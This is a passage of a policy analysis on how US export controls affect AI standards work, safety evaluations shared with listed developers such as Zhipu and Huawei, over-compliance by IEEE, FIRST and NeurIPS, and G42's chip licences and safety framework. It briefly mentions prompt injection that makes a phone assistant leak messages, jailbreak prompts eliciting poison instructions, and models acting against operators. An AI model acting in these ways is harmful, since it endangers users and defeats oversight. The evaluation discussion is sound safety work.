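BIS decided that the threat from losing American influence over standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing some low-level technology. It did not conclude that Huawei had become less dangerous. Listing Huawei had not removed it from any international committee, because a US trade list does not control their membership. The listing had only made Americans afraid to speak in front of Huawei. If Americans withdrew, other countries would write the standards and American companies would have to build products to match.

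The requirement to publish makes the concession smaller only for technology that ends up in the finished standard, which Huawei will be able to read anyway. The Linux Foundation notes that engineers often share technology that is left out of the standard. An American engineer can lawfully explain an unpublished method to Huawei and never publish it if the committee rejects it. BIS limits that loss mainly through its other condition, which excludes the most sensitive technology from the exemption.

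#### How strong is the evidence that Americans withdrew?

BIS wrote in the 2024 rule that US companies "stopped sharing information and data" in international standards bodies because of the export rules, but it gave no figures. Six US senators likewise wrote to four cabinet secretaries in 2020 that American firms had been "constrained from full participation" in 5G standards, but they did not name a company or a meeting.

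The senators also quoted a warning from the government's committee on foreign investment that China could expand its influence over 5G standards. The committee gave that warning in 2018, in its review of a bid for the American chip company Qualcomm. Huawei was listed a year later, so the warning can't be evidence of the listing's effects.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from standards organisations, their members and their lawyers, who all wanted looser rules. *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that Huawei holds more patents essential to 5G than any other firm. But such patents take years of research, and Huawei did much of that work before 2019, so the figure shows that Huawei was a strong competitor without showing that it gained because Americans fell silent.

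3GPP publishes the technical documents that companies submit to its meetings, so a researcher could count American submissions before and after May 2019, and compare groups where Huawei was active with groups where it was not. None of those who argued for the exemption seems to have presented such a count. Company lawyers quite plausibly told engineers to keep quiet, since the rules were vague and many organisations reported the same problem. But nobody has shown how often this happened, or identified a standard that was worse because of it.

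### The worry about what listed firms want from standards

One argument for keeping listed firms at a distance is that a company that gets its method into a standard can collect patent royalties from everyone who uses it, and starts with a product that already complies. According to CSIS, China's government encourages its firms to take part in standards work and to promote standards that suit the country's strategic interests. BIS similarly complained in 2024 about governments that coordinate and subsidise this work.

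Some proposals have also raised concerns about surveillance. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including Dahua, which had recently been added to the US Entity List, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, so a specification written by a camera maker could determine what a city government buys. Also in 2019, Huawei and Chinese partners proposed "New IP" at the ITU, a redesign of the internet's basic rules for sending data. Critics said it would give governments more control over users. Huawei said the proposal addressed technical needs, and the ITU has not adopted it.

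These examples are a stronger reason to scrutinise what listed firms propose than to stop Americans from talking to them. Huawei could submit New IP because it belonged to the ITU, and US export law could not have prevented it. But the law could discourage the American engineers best able to explain the technical objections from doing so. BIS's reasoning on this point seems right, though its evidence of harm is thin.

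A standard can still favour one company after a fair and open discussion, especially if that company sends more people and does more of the drafting. The exemption lets American firms compete for influence, but they have to pay for the engineers they send.

### Listed firms in AI standards bodies

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together in a committee called SC 42, part of their joint technical committee for information technology. SC 42's standards include ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Auditors can certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

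Wael William Diab, then a senior director at Huawei, became the committee's first chair, while ANSI ran its secretariat. American and Huawei staff were therefore running the committee together when BIS listed the company in 2019, and Diab kept the chair after the listing. Chairing the committee gives a company less power than it may seem to, because ISO requires chairs to act in an international capacity, not for a country or employer, and because national standards bodies cast the votes.

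The contribution of Huawei or any other listed firm to a particular standard is much harder to establish, because experts join SC 42 through their national bodies and the published standards do not list who wrote each clause. BIS wrote in 2024 that standards bodies generally identify the country behind a proposal but not the company. Huawei's early role is clear, but it does not show that Huawei shaped the text of ISO/IEC 23894 or 42001.

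Companies are more visible in the ITU, where they can join directly and submit proposals in their own names. Noah Luo of Huawei became chair of its multimedia group, Study Group 16, in 2016, and members reappointed him in 2022, almost three years after the listing. The group produced standards for evaluating AI, including ITU-T F.748.11 (2020), on benchmarks for processors that run neural networks, and F.748.12 (2021), on evaluating deep-learning software. Huawei sells such processors and has its own deep-learning software, so it has a commercial interest in how others measure them, though this doesn't establish that the tests favour Huawei.

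Neither ITU standard is mainly about safety, but in April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a smaller international body, published two standards for testing the security of generative AI. Chinese press reports said the contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and iFlytek, which is on the Entity List. American and listed firms had thus worked together on safety tests under the 2022 exemption, before BIS widened it.

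### What the exemption would cover in AI safety

BIS wrote the exemption with telecoms in mind, but in 2022 it asked whether the scope was adequate for AI. It has not published a ruling on AI safety work, so the analysis below applies the regulation's wording to three kinds of cooperation between an American company and a developer on the Entity List.

#### Drafting a published risk-management standard

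Suppose SC 42 is revising ISO/IEC 23894, and an engineer from an American AI company explains to a group that includes a Huawei delegate how the company decides when a model is too dangerous to release. The revised document will give guidance for common and repeated use, so the work is a standards-related activity. ISO sells its standards and forbids copying them, but BIS has said that neither payment nor copyright is an obstacle, provided anyone can buy the document.

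The explanation would almost certainly be EAR99 if it counts as technology at all. The exemption covers it even if the group leaves the explanation out of the final text. The engineer would have a problem only if they shared much more sensitive material, such as controlled details of how to produce a pathogen, to illustrate where a threshold lies. A general description would illustrate it equally well.

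#### Building a public safety benchmark

A benchmark usually has a set of questions or tasks, software to run them, and rules for scoring the answers. The written method looks like a standard, because it sets out how to test products consistently, and the ITU has already published benchmark methods as standards. A set of questions that a few researchers post once is a less certain case. Partners who want to rely on the exemption would do well to write up the method as a document for others to use, and to record from the start that they will publish it.

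The exemption is useful before the benchmark is published, while Zhipu and an American company are still exchanging drafts and software.

The standards rule may not cover the most important parts of a benchmark. Designers often keep some questions secret, as CAISI did with its PortBench test. They could argue that the secret questions belong to a published standard, but BIS has not said whether that is enough to qualify. Tests of dangerous abilities may also contain technology that BIS controls for more than anti-terrorism reasons, including some technology for developing hacking tools or producing pathogens. That technology falls outside the rule's permitted categories, even if the rest of the benchmark is public.

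#### Exchanging evaluation results in private

Suppose an American evaluator wants to send Zhipu a confidential report on why its model's safeguards fail, and the report is detailed enough to count as technology under the export rules. The exemption does not cover the report if it is unrelated to a standard, even if the evaluator and Zhipu belong to the same committee and talk during one of its meetings.

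BIS knew that safety information might fall into this gap. In comments on the 2022 rule, one organisation complained that it was missing time-sensitive warnings about cyber incidents because its information-sharing did not count as a standards-related activity. Others asked BIS to add discussions of emerging issues to the definition, but the 2024 version does not mention them.

The result may be different if the evaluator is checking the model against a published standard. The definition includes conformity assessment, and it requires the standard to be public but not the results. An evaluator who finds that Zhipu's model fails a published safety test could argue that explaining the failure helps Zhipu apply the standard.

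Commenters gave BIS the close parallel of a "plugfest", where competing manufacturers meet in private before releasing their products, test whether they work together, and exchange the technical details needed to fix any fault. The Linux Foundation reads BIS's reply as accepting that plugfests, and disclosures of security flaws related to a standard, are covered. That reading is plausible but not certain, because BIS said only that it agreed with "most" of a group of comments that included the one on plugfests. An evaluator would be wise to ask for an advisory opinion before relying on it.

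This route also needs a standard with specific requirements that a model can be tested against. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess and manage its risks, but it doesn't set a rate at which a model must refuse to help with a cyberattack. An auditor could discuss Zhipu's management procedures under it, but would struggle to connect a diagnosis of one model's weak safeguards to any clause. Detailed public standards for model behaviour would therefore make private safety reports to listed developers easier to defend legally, unless Washington created a separate exemption for safety work.

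BIS has allowed something like that before. The temporary licence of May 2019 let companies tell Huawei about security flaws in its existing networks and phones, if they did so as part of continuing security research. It did not require them to publish the findings or connect them to a standard.

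## When organisations exclude more than the law requires

The vague export rules of 2019 also affected organisations that don't write standards. Some over-complied, excluding a listed company or its staff from activities that the law still allowed. IEEE, the engineering association, barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers in May 2019. FIRST, the worldwide forum of security incident-response teams, suspended Huawei that September. In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, announced it would refuse papers from a wide range of organisations under US sanctions. IEEE and NeurIPS reversed their decisions within days, but it is unclear whether FIRST ever did.

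### IEEE and the Huawei reviewers

IEEE has about 200 publications and had 422,000 members in 2019, more than half of them outside the United States, according to Associated Press' *Tech group eases stance on Huawei as Beijing lashes* (2019). It issued its first guidance on Huawei on 22 May, six days after the company was listed. Mervis reported in *In reversal, science publisher IEEE drops ban on using Huawei scientists* (2019) that on 28 May IEEE told journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer act as reviewers.

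Editors send reviewers unpublished technical information, and IEEE worried that sending it to a Huawei employee could look like an export to a listed company. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) told members that the association had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from "potential legal risk that could have involved significant penalties".

The law did not require IEEE's ban. Under the EAR, the information in a manuscript counts as published when the author submits it to a journal's reviewers, including foreign ones, and intends it to become public if accepted. The paper is then outside the export rules, even if a reviewer's employer is on the Entity List. IEEE had either missed this provision or didn't trust it, and asked the government for clarification.

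Meanwhile, Zhang Haixia, a nanotechnology scientist at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE boards in protest. On 30 May the China Computer Federation, the country's leading association of computer scientists, suspended ties with IEEE's Communications Society (Zhao, 2019). It also urged its more than 50,000 members not to review papers for the society or submit any to it, according to South China Morning Post's *China computer research body cuts ties with IEEE in protest*. IEEE's president-elect, Toshio Fukuda, said that he had not known how the decision was made and that it violated the academic community's fundamental values, according to a Chinese newspaper cited by Sixth Tone (2019).

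IEEE lifted the ban on 2 June, saying that the Commerce Department had clarified the rules. Lin reports in *IEEE reverses ban on Huawei after backlash from Chinese scientists* that the announcement came hours after ten Chinese scientific associations published an open letter condemning the ban. The ban had lasted five days from the notice to editors, or eleven from the first guidance. Lifting it avoided a possible confrontation at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference that IEEE was sponsoring in California two weeks later (Synced, 2019).

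The replacement guidance from IEEE (2019) shows how much the law had already allowed. A listed company's employees may review and edit papers, speak at public conferences, vote in leadership meetings and join technical email lists with public archives. The company itself may sponsor a conference. The guidance doesn't cover private conversations, and IEEE told members to consult their own lawyers about them.

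The ban probably did little damage to the journals because it was so short. Zhang said she would rejoin. It is unclear whether the China Computer Federation formally restored its ties with the Communications Society.

### FIRST and Huawei's security team

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) connects the teams that handle computer break-ins for companies, governments and universities. It had 387 teams in 83 countries shortly before the suspension, according to a FIRST presentation. *Zyxel joins FIRST, boosting global product security role* (Knowles, 2025) describes it as a closed information-sharing network that has grown to 830 teams in 113 countries. A new team needs two existing members to sponsor it.

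Members exchange information, tools and methods, according to SonicWall (2018), a security company that had just joined. For example, a team that sees criminals exploiting an unknown flaw can warn other teams before the flaw is public. The warning is most useful while few people know about the flaw, which is when the warning is least likely to count as published under the export rules.

Huawei's product security team joined FIRST in 2010. In September 2019, FIRST suspended Huawei after taking legal advice (Isaac 2019, *Huawei Suspended From Global Forum Aimed at Combating Cybersecurity Breaches*, Wall Street Journal). According to Segal (2019, *Cyber Week in Review*), the problem was that it was unclear whether the information members shared was a restricted technology export. FIRST said it regretted the suspension and would work with the US authorities and Huawei to resolve the concerns.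 Udemans (2019) also reports that FIRST called for security teams to be free to cooperate even when governments impose sanctions.

#### What members could lawfully tell Huawei

When FIRST suspended Huawei, American companies already had permission to tell it about some security flaws. In May 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a temporary licence that covered vulnerabilities in items "owned, possessed, or controlled" by Huawei or its listed affiliates. The disclosure had to be part of continuing security research critical to keeping existing networks, equipment and handsets reliable. BIS renewed the licence in August and again in November. *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* (2019), an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that the licence still covered vulnerability disclosures.

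An American member of FIRST could therefore tell Huawei about a flaw in a Huawei router already in service. It could probably also report a flaw in another company's software that Huawei had built into its phones, since Huawei possessed that software. But the licence did not cover a flaw in a product still in development, and probably did not cover a new attack on equipment that Huawei neither made nor used.

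The licence's written certification is manageable for one report to one company, but much harder on a network where a member may need to warn hundreds of teams, including Huawei's, within an hour.

FIRST had more reason to worry than IEEE did. A month earlier, BIS had warned standards bodies about sharing unpublished technology on members-only websites, and FIRST was also members-only.

Even so, FIRST did not have to exclude Huawei from everything. Under US export rules, Huawei could still send warnings to the other members and receive published material and reports about its own products. FIRST could have offered it a restricted membership on those terms, though someone would have had to sort out which messages Huawei could receive.

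RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, uses a partial restriction of this kind. Its *Latest EU Sanctions / 2022 Invoices* explains that a member under EU sanctions can't obtain new addresses or transfer any, but keeps the addresses and service agreement it already has. A partial restriction is easier to apply to addresses than to a conversation among security engineers.

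#### How long the suspension lasted

It is not clear whether Huawei returned to FIRST. Huawei's website gives the year its team joined but does not mention the suspension or a return. FIRST promised to work with the authorities, but no announcement that settled the matter followed.

The harm from the suspension is just as hard to measure. Udemans warned that it could put a vast number of Huawei's users at risk, which is plausible because Huawei might hear of an attack later than it would have as a member. But no published investigation seems to have traced a break-in to the suspension, and Huawei's customers could not tell that a warning had come late.

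The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself decided that some security contact with Huawei was worth keeping. It ended the temporary licence in August 2020 but made a narrower version of the vulnerability permission permanent. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) reports that 13 companies and trade associations supported the temporary licence, while 12 individual or anonymous commenters were highly critical of it. One supporter argued that millions of customers, including some in the United States, would otherwise get no security updates. BIS found the comments on cybersecurity particularly persuasive.

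The permanent version applies only to Huawei and its listed affiliates, as White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions* explains, so it does not cover Zhipu. It gave FIRST a firmer legal basis for readmitting Huawei on limited terms.

### NeurIPS and the wrong sanctions list

On 23 March 2026, the California-based foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for that December's conference in Sydney. In it, the foundation said it could not provide services such as peer review and publication to sanctioned organisations, and linked to a US Treasury search tool for their names.

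The tool covers the SDN List, which names parties US persons may not provide services to, and other Treasury lists with much narrower restrictions. One of these lists names Chinese companies whose securities Americans may not buy, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Read literally, the handbook's wording would have excluded a paper from a Huawei researcher because Americans may not invest in Huawei.

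The Treasury's tool does not search the Commerce Department's Entity List, but much of the coverage treated the ban as covering companies on US trade blacklists generally. Huawei is on the Entity List too, but Zhipu, which is on it and apparently on none of the Treasury's lists, would probably have escaped the ban. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly puts Huawei, SenseTime and SMIC on the Treasury's SDN List.

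An Entity List entry would not have justified the ban either, because papers submitted for open publication are outside the EAR.

#### What NeurIPS still excludes

NeurIPS withdrew the wider rule on 27 March, after four days, and kept the part about the SDN List. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* says that the conference will not accept papers from anyone on that list, or from anyone it reasonably believes is affiliated with a listed party. A researcher at Huawei or Zhipu can therefore submit a paper, but a researcher at Sber cannot. (The page places the sanctions office in the State Department. It belongs to the Treasury.)

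Even this narrower rule may be stricter than the law. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, the Treasury in 2004 reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under US embargo. IEEE's journals could then keep reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran and Cuba. But that decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, so it doesn't settle whether a conference may review work by an SDN-listed organisation. Yasser Roudi, a researcher at King's College London, suggested that NeurIPS should at least say whether it had asked the Treasury for an exemption.

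#### The boycott and what remained of it

The China Computer Federation objected on 25 March, two days after the handbook came out. It asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers or do any academic work for the conference unless the rule changed. Some people the rule did not affect also protested. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to a listed institution, refused to referee any papers for the 2026 conference.

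The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, went further on 27 March. It stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS and, Reuters reported, said it would no longer count papers accepted there as research output in its funding programmes.

NeurIPS reversed the rule later that day. Baptista, also writing for Reuters, quotes the organisers' apology, in which they accepted responsibility and blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* quotes their statement that they had linked to a tool with a "significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law imposed on them.

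The Chinese response outlasted the rule. The Wire China reported on 19 April that the China Association for Science and Technology would still not count papers from the 2026 conference, and there is no sign that it has since reversed that decision. The China Computer Federation does not seem to have withdrawn its call either, though the call arguably lapsed once NeurIPS met its condition.

The lasting harm was therefore mainly to Chinese researchers, whose own association would not credit them for NeurIPS papers, even though the conference was willing to accept their work again. One scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit because they feared seeming "politically incorrect" and harming their careers. The conference could suffer too, since China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers presented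 the year before. The Wire China also reports that Chinese scientific bodies had begun asking the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. The mistake lasted four days, but it gave some support to people who want Chinese AI research to depend less on American institutions.

### Why organisations over-comply

Fear of punishment is the most obvious cause. A wilful violation of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and IEEE warned members about both in its guidance. Companies can pay far more. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines through South Korea to a company on the Entity List without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security called it the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed.

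That case involved shipments of heavy equipment, and no comparable penalty is known for reviewing a paper or reporting a software flaw. But the law also treats releasing technology as an export, so a lawyer can't tell a client that there is no risk.

Unclear rules make the fear worse. IEEE could resolve its problem with one answer from the Commerce Department, but FIRST would have needed an answer for each type of message its members send. Companies in standards work waited years for a clear rule, and CSIS found that American firms had limited or given up their participation "out of an abundance of caution".

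A lack of money for lawyers does not easily explain these three decisions, because IEEE is a large organisation and FIRST and NeurIPS both had legal advice. A small budget matters more when an organisation wants to stop excluding someone. Excluding a listed company costs nothing, but including it safely may mean paying a lawyer to study its entry on the list, classify the information and perhaps apply for a licence.

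Organisations also have little to gain by taking the risk. Keeping Huawei in FIRST would have mostly benefited people who use Huawei's equipment, while FIRST and its American members would have faced the penalty if FIRST had got the law wrong. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," a computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China.

Nobody knows how common over-compliance is. These three organisations had to announce their decisions because they were removing people who already took part, but an organisation that never invites Zhipu has nothing to announce.

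### Why a boycott worked against IEEE and NeurIPS but not FIRST

IEEE and NeurIPS depend on researchers who write papers and review them without pay. Chinese researchers do a large share of that work, and they belong to national associations that can ask tens of thousands of people to stop at once. The rules named companies, but many of the people who threatened to withdraw worked at universities that the rules did not cover. Neither organisation could easily have replaced them all.

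Both organisations could also give way without breaking the law. A boycott can prompt an organisation to check its legal advice, but a forbidden export remains unlawful. If the EAR had prohibited Huawei's staff from reviewing papers, IEEE would have had to choose between losing its Chinese members and applying for a licence.

The timing does not prove that the boycotts caused the reversals. IEEE reversed course within hours of the ten associations' letter, but it had already asked the government for advice and was waiting for the answer. NeurIPS only had to correct a link, and might have done so anyway once somebody pointed out the mistake. Still, the pressure probably made both organisations act faster, since it seems unlikely that either would have apologised or explained itself so promptly if only Huawei had complained.

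Huawei had much less power over FIRST. It was one team among several hundred, and it couldn't threaten to stop cooperating because FIRST had already suspended it. Other members could have threatened to leave in protest, but none is known to have done so, and leaving would have meant losing the warnings they had joined to receive.

FIRST also suspended one of the teams from Kaspersky, the Russian security company, in March 2022. Kaspersky (2022) protested that the decision hurt the whole security community and called into question "the fundamental principle of trust". FIRST had made much the same argument about Huawei two and a half years earlier.

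FIRST also had a harder legal problem than the other two, since its members share unpublished information in private. It might have resisted a large boycott as well, because giving in could have exposed its American members to prosecution.

### What a small evaluator can learn from these cases

A small AI evaluator considering private contact with Zhipu is in a position more like FIRST's than NeurIPS's. It would be sending unpublished findings to a single company. If it decided not to, no association would organise a boycott, and probably nobody outside the evaluator would notice. Its easiest choice is to test the public weights, publish a summary and send Zhipu nothing.

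The evaluator can avoid much of this over-compliance by judging each activity separately, as IEEE did in its second guidance, instead of accepting or rejecting the developer as a whole. It needs a lawyer mainly for confidential technical findings, and it will have fewer of these if it decides before testing which findings it will publish. Following a conference organiser's policy won't protect the evaluator in a private conversation after the session, as IEEE warned its own members.

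It also needs to check which list the developer is on and read the entry. NeurIPS got into trouble because a search tool returned names and the organisers didn't check what each listing prohibited. An evaluator that treated Zhipu like an SDN-listed company would give up many lawful exchanges. Treating Sber like Zhipu would be far more dangerous, since the Treasury prohibits services that the Commerce Department allows.

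IEEE's experience suggests that officials can answer a legal question quickly when a large organisation asks during a public row. A small evaluator that asked BIS for an advisory opinion might wait much longer. Several evaluators could share the cost of one carefully drafted request, because they would all want to know whether a report on why a model's safeguards fail counts as controlled technology.

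If the developer is Huawei, the evaluator may already have permission to report a flaw privately. The permanent permission was meant to cover security vulnerabilities in handsets, which seems to include a hidden instruction that makes the AI assistant on existing Huawei phones leak a user's messages. A prompt that gets the same assistant to explain how to make a poison is less clearly covered, because BIS wrote the permission for the security of networks and devices and does not appear to have applied it to the behaviour of AI models. An evaluator that found either fault in a Zhipu model could not use the permission. US export law may therefore make it easier to report a dangerous flaw privately to Huawei than to Zhipu, although only Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments.

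## G42 and access to chips on conditions

The US government never blacklisted G42, but for several years the company needed its permission to buy advanced American chips. That let Washington set conditions on the sales. G42's record shows what those conditions were and whether any of them made AI safer.

G42 is based in Abu Dhabi, runs data centres in the Middle East and elsewhere, and develops AI models. Its best-known model is Jais, an Arabic-language model with public weights. The UAE's national security adviser oversees the company, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

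### Choosing American technology over Chinese

US officials feared that China would get American technology through G42, which had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List.

By then G42 had begun to change its suppliers. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* reports that G42 announced in late 2023 that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its investments in China and moving to non-Chinese technology. Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42* specifically mentions G42's promise to drop Chinese hardware suppliers. These are the company's own statements, and they don't show how much Chinese equipment it had removed by any given date.

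Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft (2024) said a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement governed the partnership. Despite the name, the agreement is between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments. It covers trade and security law, as well as the responsible development and deployment of AI.

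Those last words are the part of the agreement that comes closest to addressing the safety of G42's own models. Microsoft's announcement does not say whether G42 must, for example, test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Microsoft is well placed to see whether G42 complies, since it has a board seat and shares infrastructure with the company. But its $1.5 billion investment in the partnership also gives it a reason not to report a breach.

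### The chip licences

The first large shipments went to Microsoft's own data centres in the Emirates. In November 2025 Microsoft said its investment in the country would total $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. It said that licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to bring in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more.

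G42 waited longer for its own chips. The American and Emirati governments agreed a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. The Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 six months later, on 19 November, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gave no details. Press reports during the wait attributed the delay to American pressure over investments the Emirates had promised to make in the United States, and none is known to have attributed it to a dispute about model safety.

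In July 2026 BIS went much further. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets G42 and its cloud company, Core42, receive any number of advanced chips without a licence. The approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two companies have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to keep their status.

The rule's preamble does not explain what a company has to do to become American. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. Such a sale might be a step towards becoming American, but selling only a small stake would leave control in Abu Dhabi.

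It is unclear how this exemption fits with the November 2026 chip rule, which restored licence requirements for country groups that include the Emirates. Either way, G42 depends on American permission, because BIS can withdraw the exemption or let it lapse.

#### Objections to the July rule

G42 is building the largest computing centre outside the United States. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported that critics feared the centre's computing power could be rented to Beijing. A Chinese developer could then train a model on American chips that never left Abu Dhabi. The July rule did not waive the controls on particular uses and users, and the November rule addresses this risk directly by limiting rented computing.

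Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary on the July change inaccurate. Core42 expects the change to make AI more secure, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected on other grounds. The rule promises a favourable review of licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm that G42 helped to found. As CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its risks to national security. Even if the investment did not influence the rule, it makes other countries harder to persuade that the United States grants access to chips according to how responsibly buyers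 behave.

### G42's safety framework

G42 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, five weeks after Microsoft announced its investment. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, the state-backed laboratory that makes the Falcon models, also signed. G42 (2025) published its safety framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the deadline, and credited METR and SaferAI, another non-profit working on AI risk, with helping to develop it.

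#### Thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the main provisions. The framework sets thresholds for two kinds of danger:

- **Biological threats:** the model could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or could help design new weapons with substantially greater potential for damage.
- **Offensive cybersecurity:** the model could automate powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage.

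G42's press release adds autonomous decision-making to the list, but the summary on G42's website describes autonomous operation only as a possible future addition. The framework therefore seems to have no threshold yet for a model that acts against its operators' wishes.

As a model becomes more dangerous, G42 has to move it up two scales of protection, each with four levels. One scale covers misuse by customers. At level 2, even a determined user should not be able to get weapons advice reliably, and at level 4 the safeguards should withstand attackers with state support. The other scale covers theft of the model's weights. Level 1 allows open release, and level 4 requires security that can resist state-backed theft.

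The framework also requires G42 to restrict a model's deployment if the safeguards against misuse fall short of the required level, and to stop developing the model's capabilities further if the protection against theft falls short. Zhipu promised in Seoul to write rules of this kind, which outsiders can use to hold a company to account. But G42 describes its thresholds in words rather than test scores, so it has to judge for itself when a model has crossed one.

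#### Testing and outside review

G42 first runs public and in-house tests for the dangerous ability. If its model scores lower on relevant public tests than another organisation's model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This spares a company that trails the leaders much expensive testing. It also means G42 relies on someone else's assessment and on having set up its own test correctly. Japan's institute first gave GLM-5.3 a very low score for hacking because of faulty settings, and under G42's rule a score like that could have ended the assessment.

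If initial tests can't rule out a danger, G42 promises to test the model more closely. Its testers will use techniques such as further training to get past the model's refusals, and may test it in Arabic or Hindi if it was built for those languages. Testing in those languages is valuable because safeguards that work in English often work less well in others.

A governance board oversees compliance. Its four named leaders are all G42 executives, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. G42 also promised annual external reviews and a public transparency report. In the announcement, G42 did not name a reviewer, promise to publish the reviews or give anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

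#### Evidence of use

The clearest sign that G42 has put the framework into practice is the X-Risks Leaderboard it launched at the same time, an open platform that measures models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard shows that G42 built tests, but not that a result has ever changed what the company released.

G42 scheduled the last phase of the rollout to begin a year after the start, in about February 2026, so at least one external review and one transparency report are now due. These would be better evidence than the framework, particularly if they named the models G42 tested and the levels it assigned to them.

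G42 has since joined another group concerned with AI security, the Open Secure AI Alliance. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reported its membership on 28 July 2026, less than three weeks after BIS lifted the licence requirement. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that frontier open models were essential. G42 also had a commercial reason to join, because it buys chips from Nvidia, which started the alliance.

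### Whether the chips bought any safety

Most of what Washington obtained protects American technology and interests.

| Condition or promise | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Dropping Chinese suppliers and investments (2023) | Keeps American technology from China |
| Agreement with Microsoft (2024) | Protects technology, and may cover model safety depending on its detailed terms |
| Security and reporting requirements (2025) | Make it harder to divert or misuse the chips |
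| Becoming a US company, or applying again (2026) | Brings G42 more firmly under American law |
| Matching Emirati investment in US data centres (2025, reaffirmed 2026) | Economic benefit to the United States |
| Thresholds and outside reviews (G42's own framework, 2025) | Reduce risk from G42's models |

No licence is publicly known to require G42 to evaluate a model or keep a safety framework. The detailed terms of licences are not public, so one could contain such a clause, but the reasons officials have given make this unlikely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the July change by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support in the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. Other companies in the UAE can apply for the same approval. BIS says it will consider their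 compliance record along with US national security and foreign policy interests, but does not mention the safety of their models.

BIS also evidently did not require a framework from the American companies it approved alongside G42. The eight companies include Apple and Oracle, neither of which was among the twelve that METR had found with published frameworks by December 2025. Anthropic, which published one of the first frameworks in 2023, is not on the list, though it may not have asked for approval.

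The need for chips doesn't explain G42's framework very well either. The Technology Innovation Institute faced the same national restrictions and had made the same pledge, yet it was missing from METR's list. South Korea's Naver did publish a framework, although its country faced no comparable chip controls. G42 published just before the Seoul deadline, so the pledge is the simpler explanation. G42 may well have also wanted to look trustworthy in Washington, since it signed the pledge soon after the Microsoft agreement and had recently faced calls to be blacklisted.

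The security conditions have some value for AI safety. Guards, access controls and customer checks make it harder for a criminal group to rent computing power or steal a model. This protection matters more for the models that other companies run in the Emirates than for G42's own. OpenAI, for instance, is a partner in Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project there. A thief who copied one of OpenAI's leading models could do far more harm than someone who misused G42's Jais, which anyone can already download.

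This also partly excuses the US government for not asking about G42's models in 2024, when they were well behind the leaders. The excuse weakens as G42 receives more chips, because it could use them to train far more capable models. The April 2027 deadline gives BIS a good opportunity to ask for more. Before renewing the approval, BIS could require G42 to publish its latest external review, which would be a small burden if the company has kept its promises.

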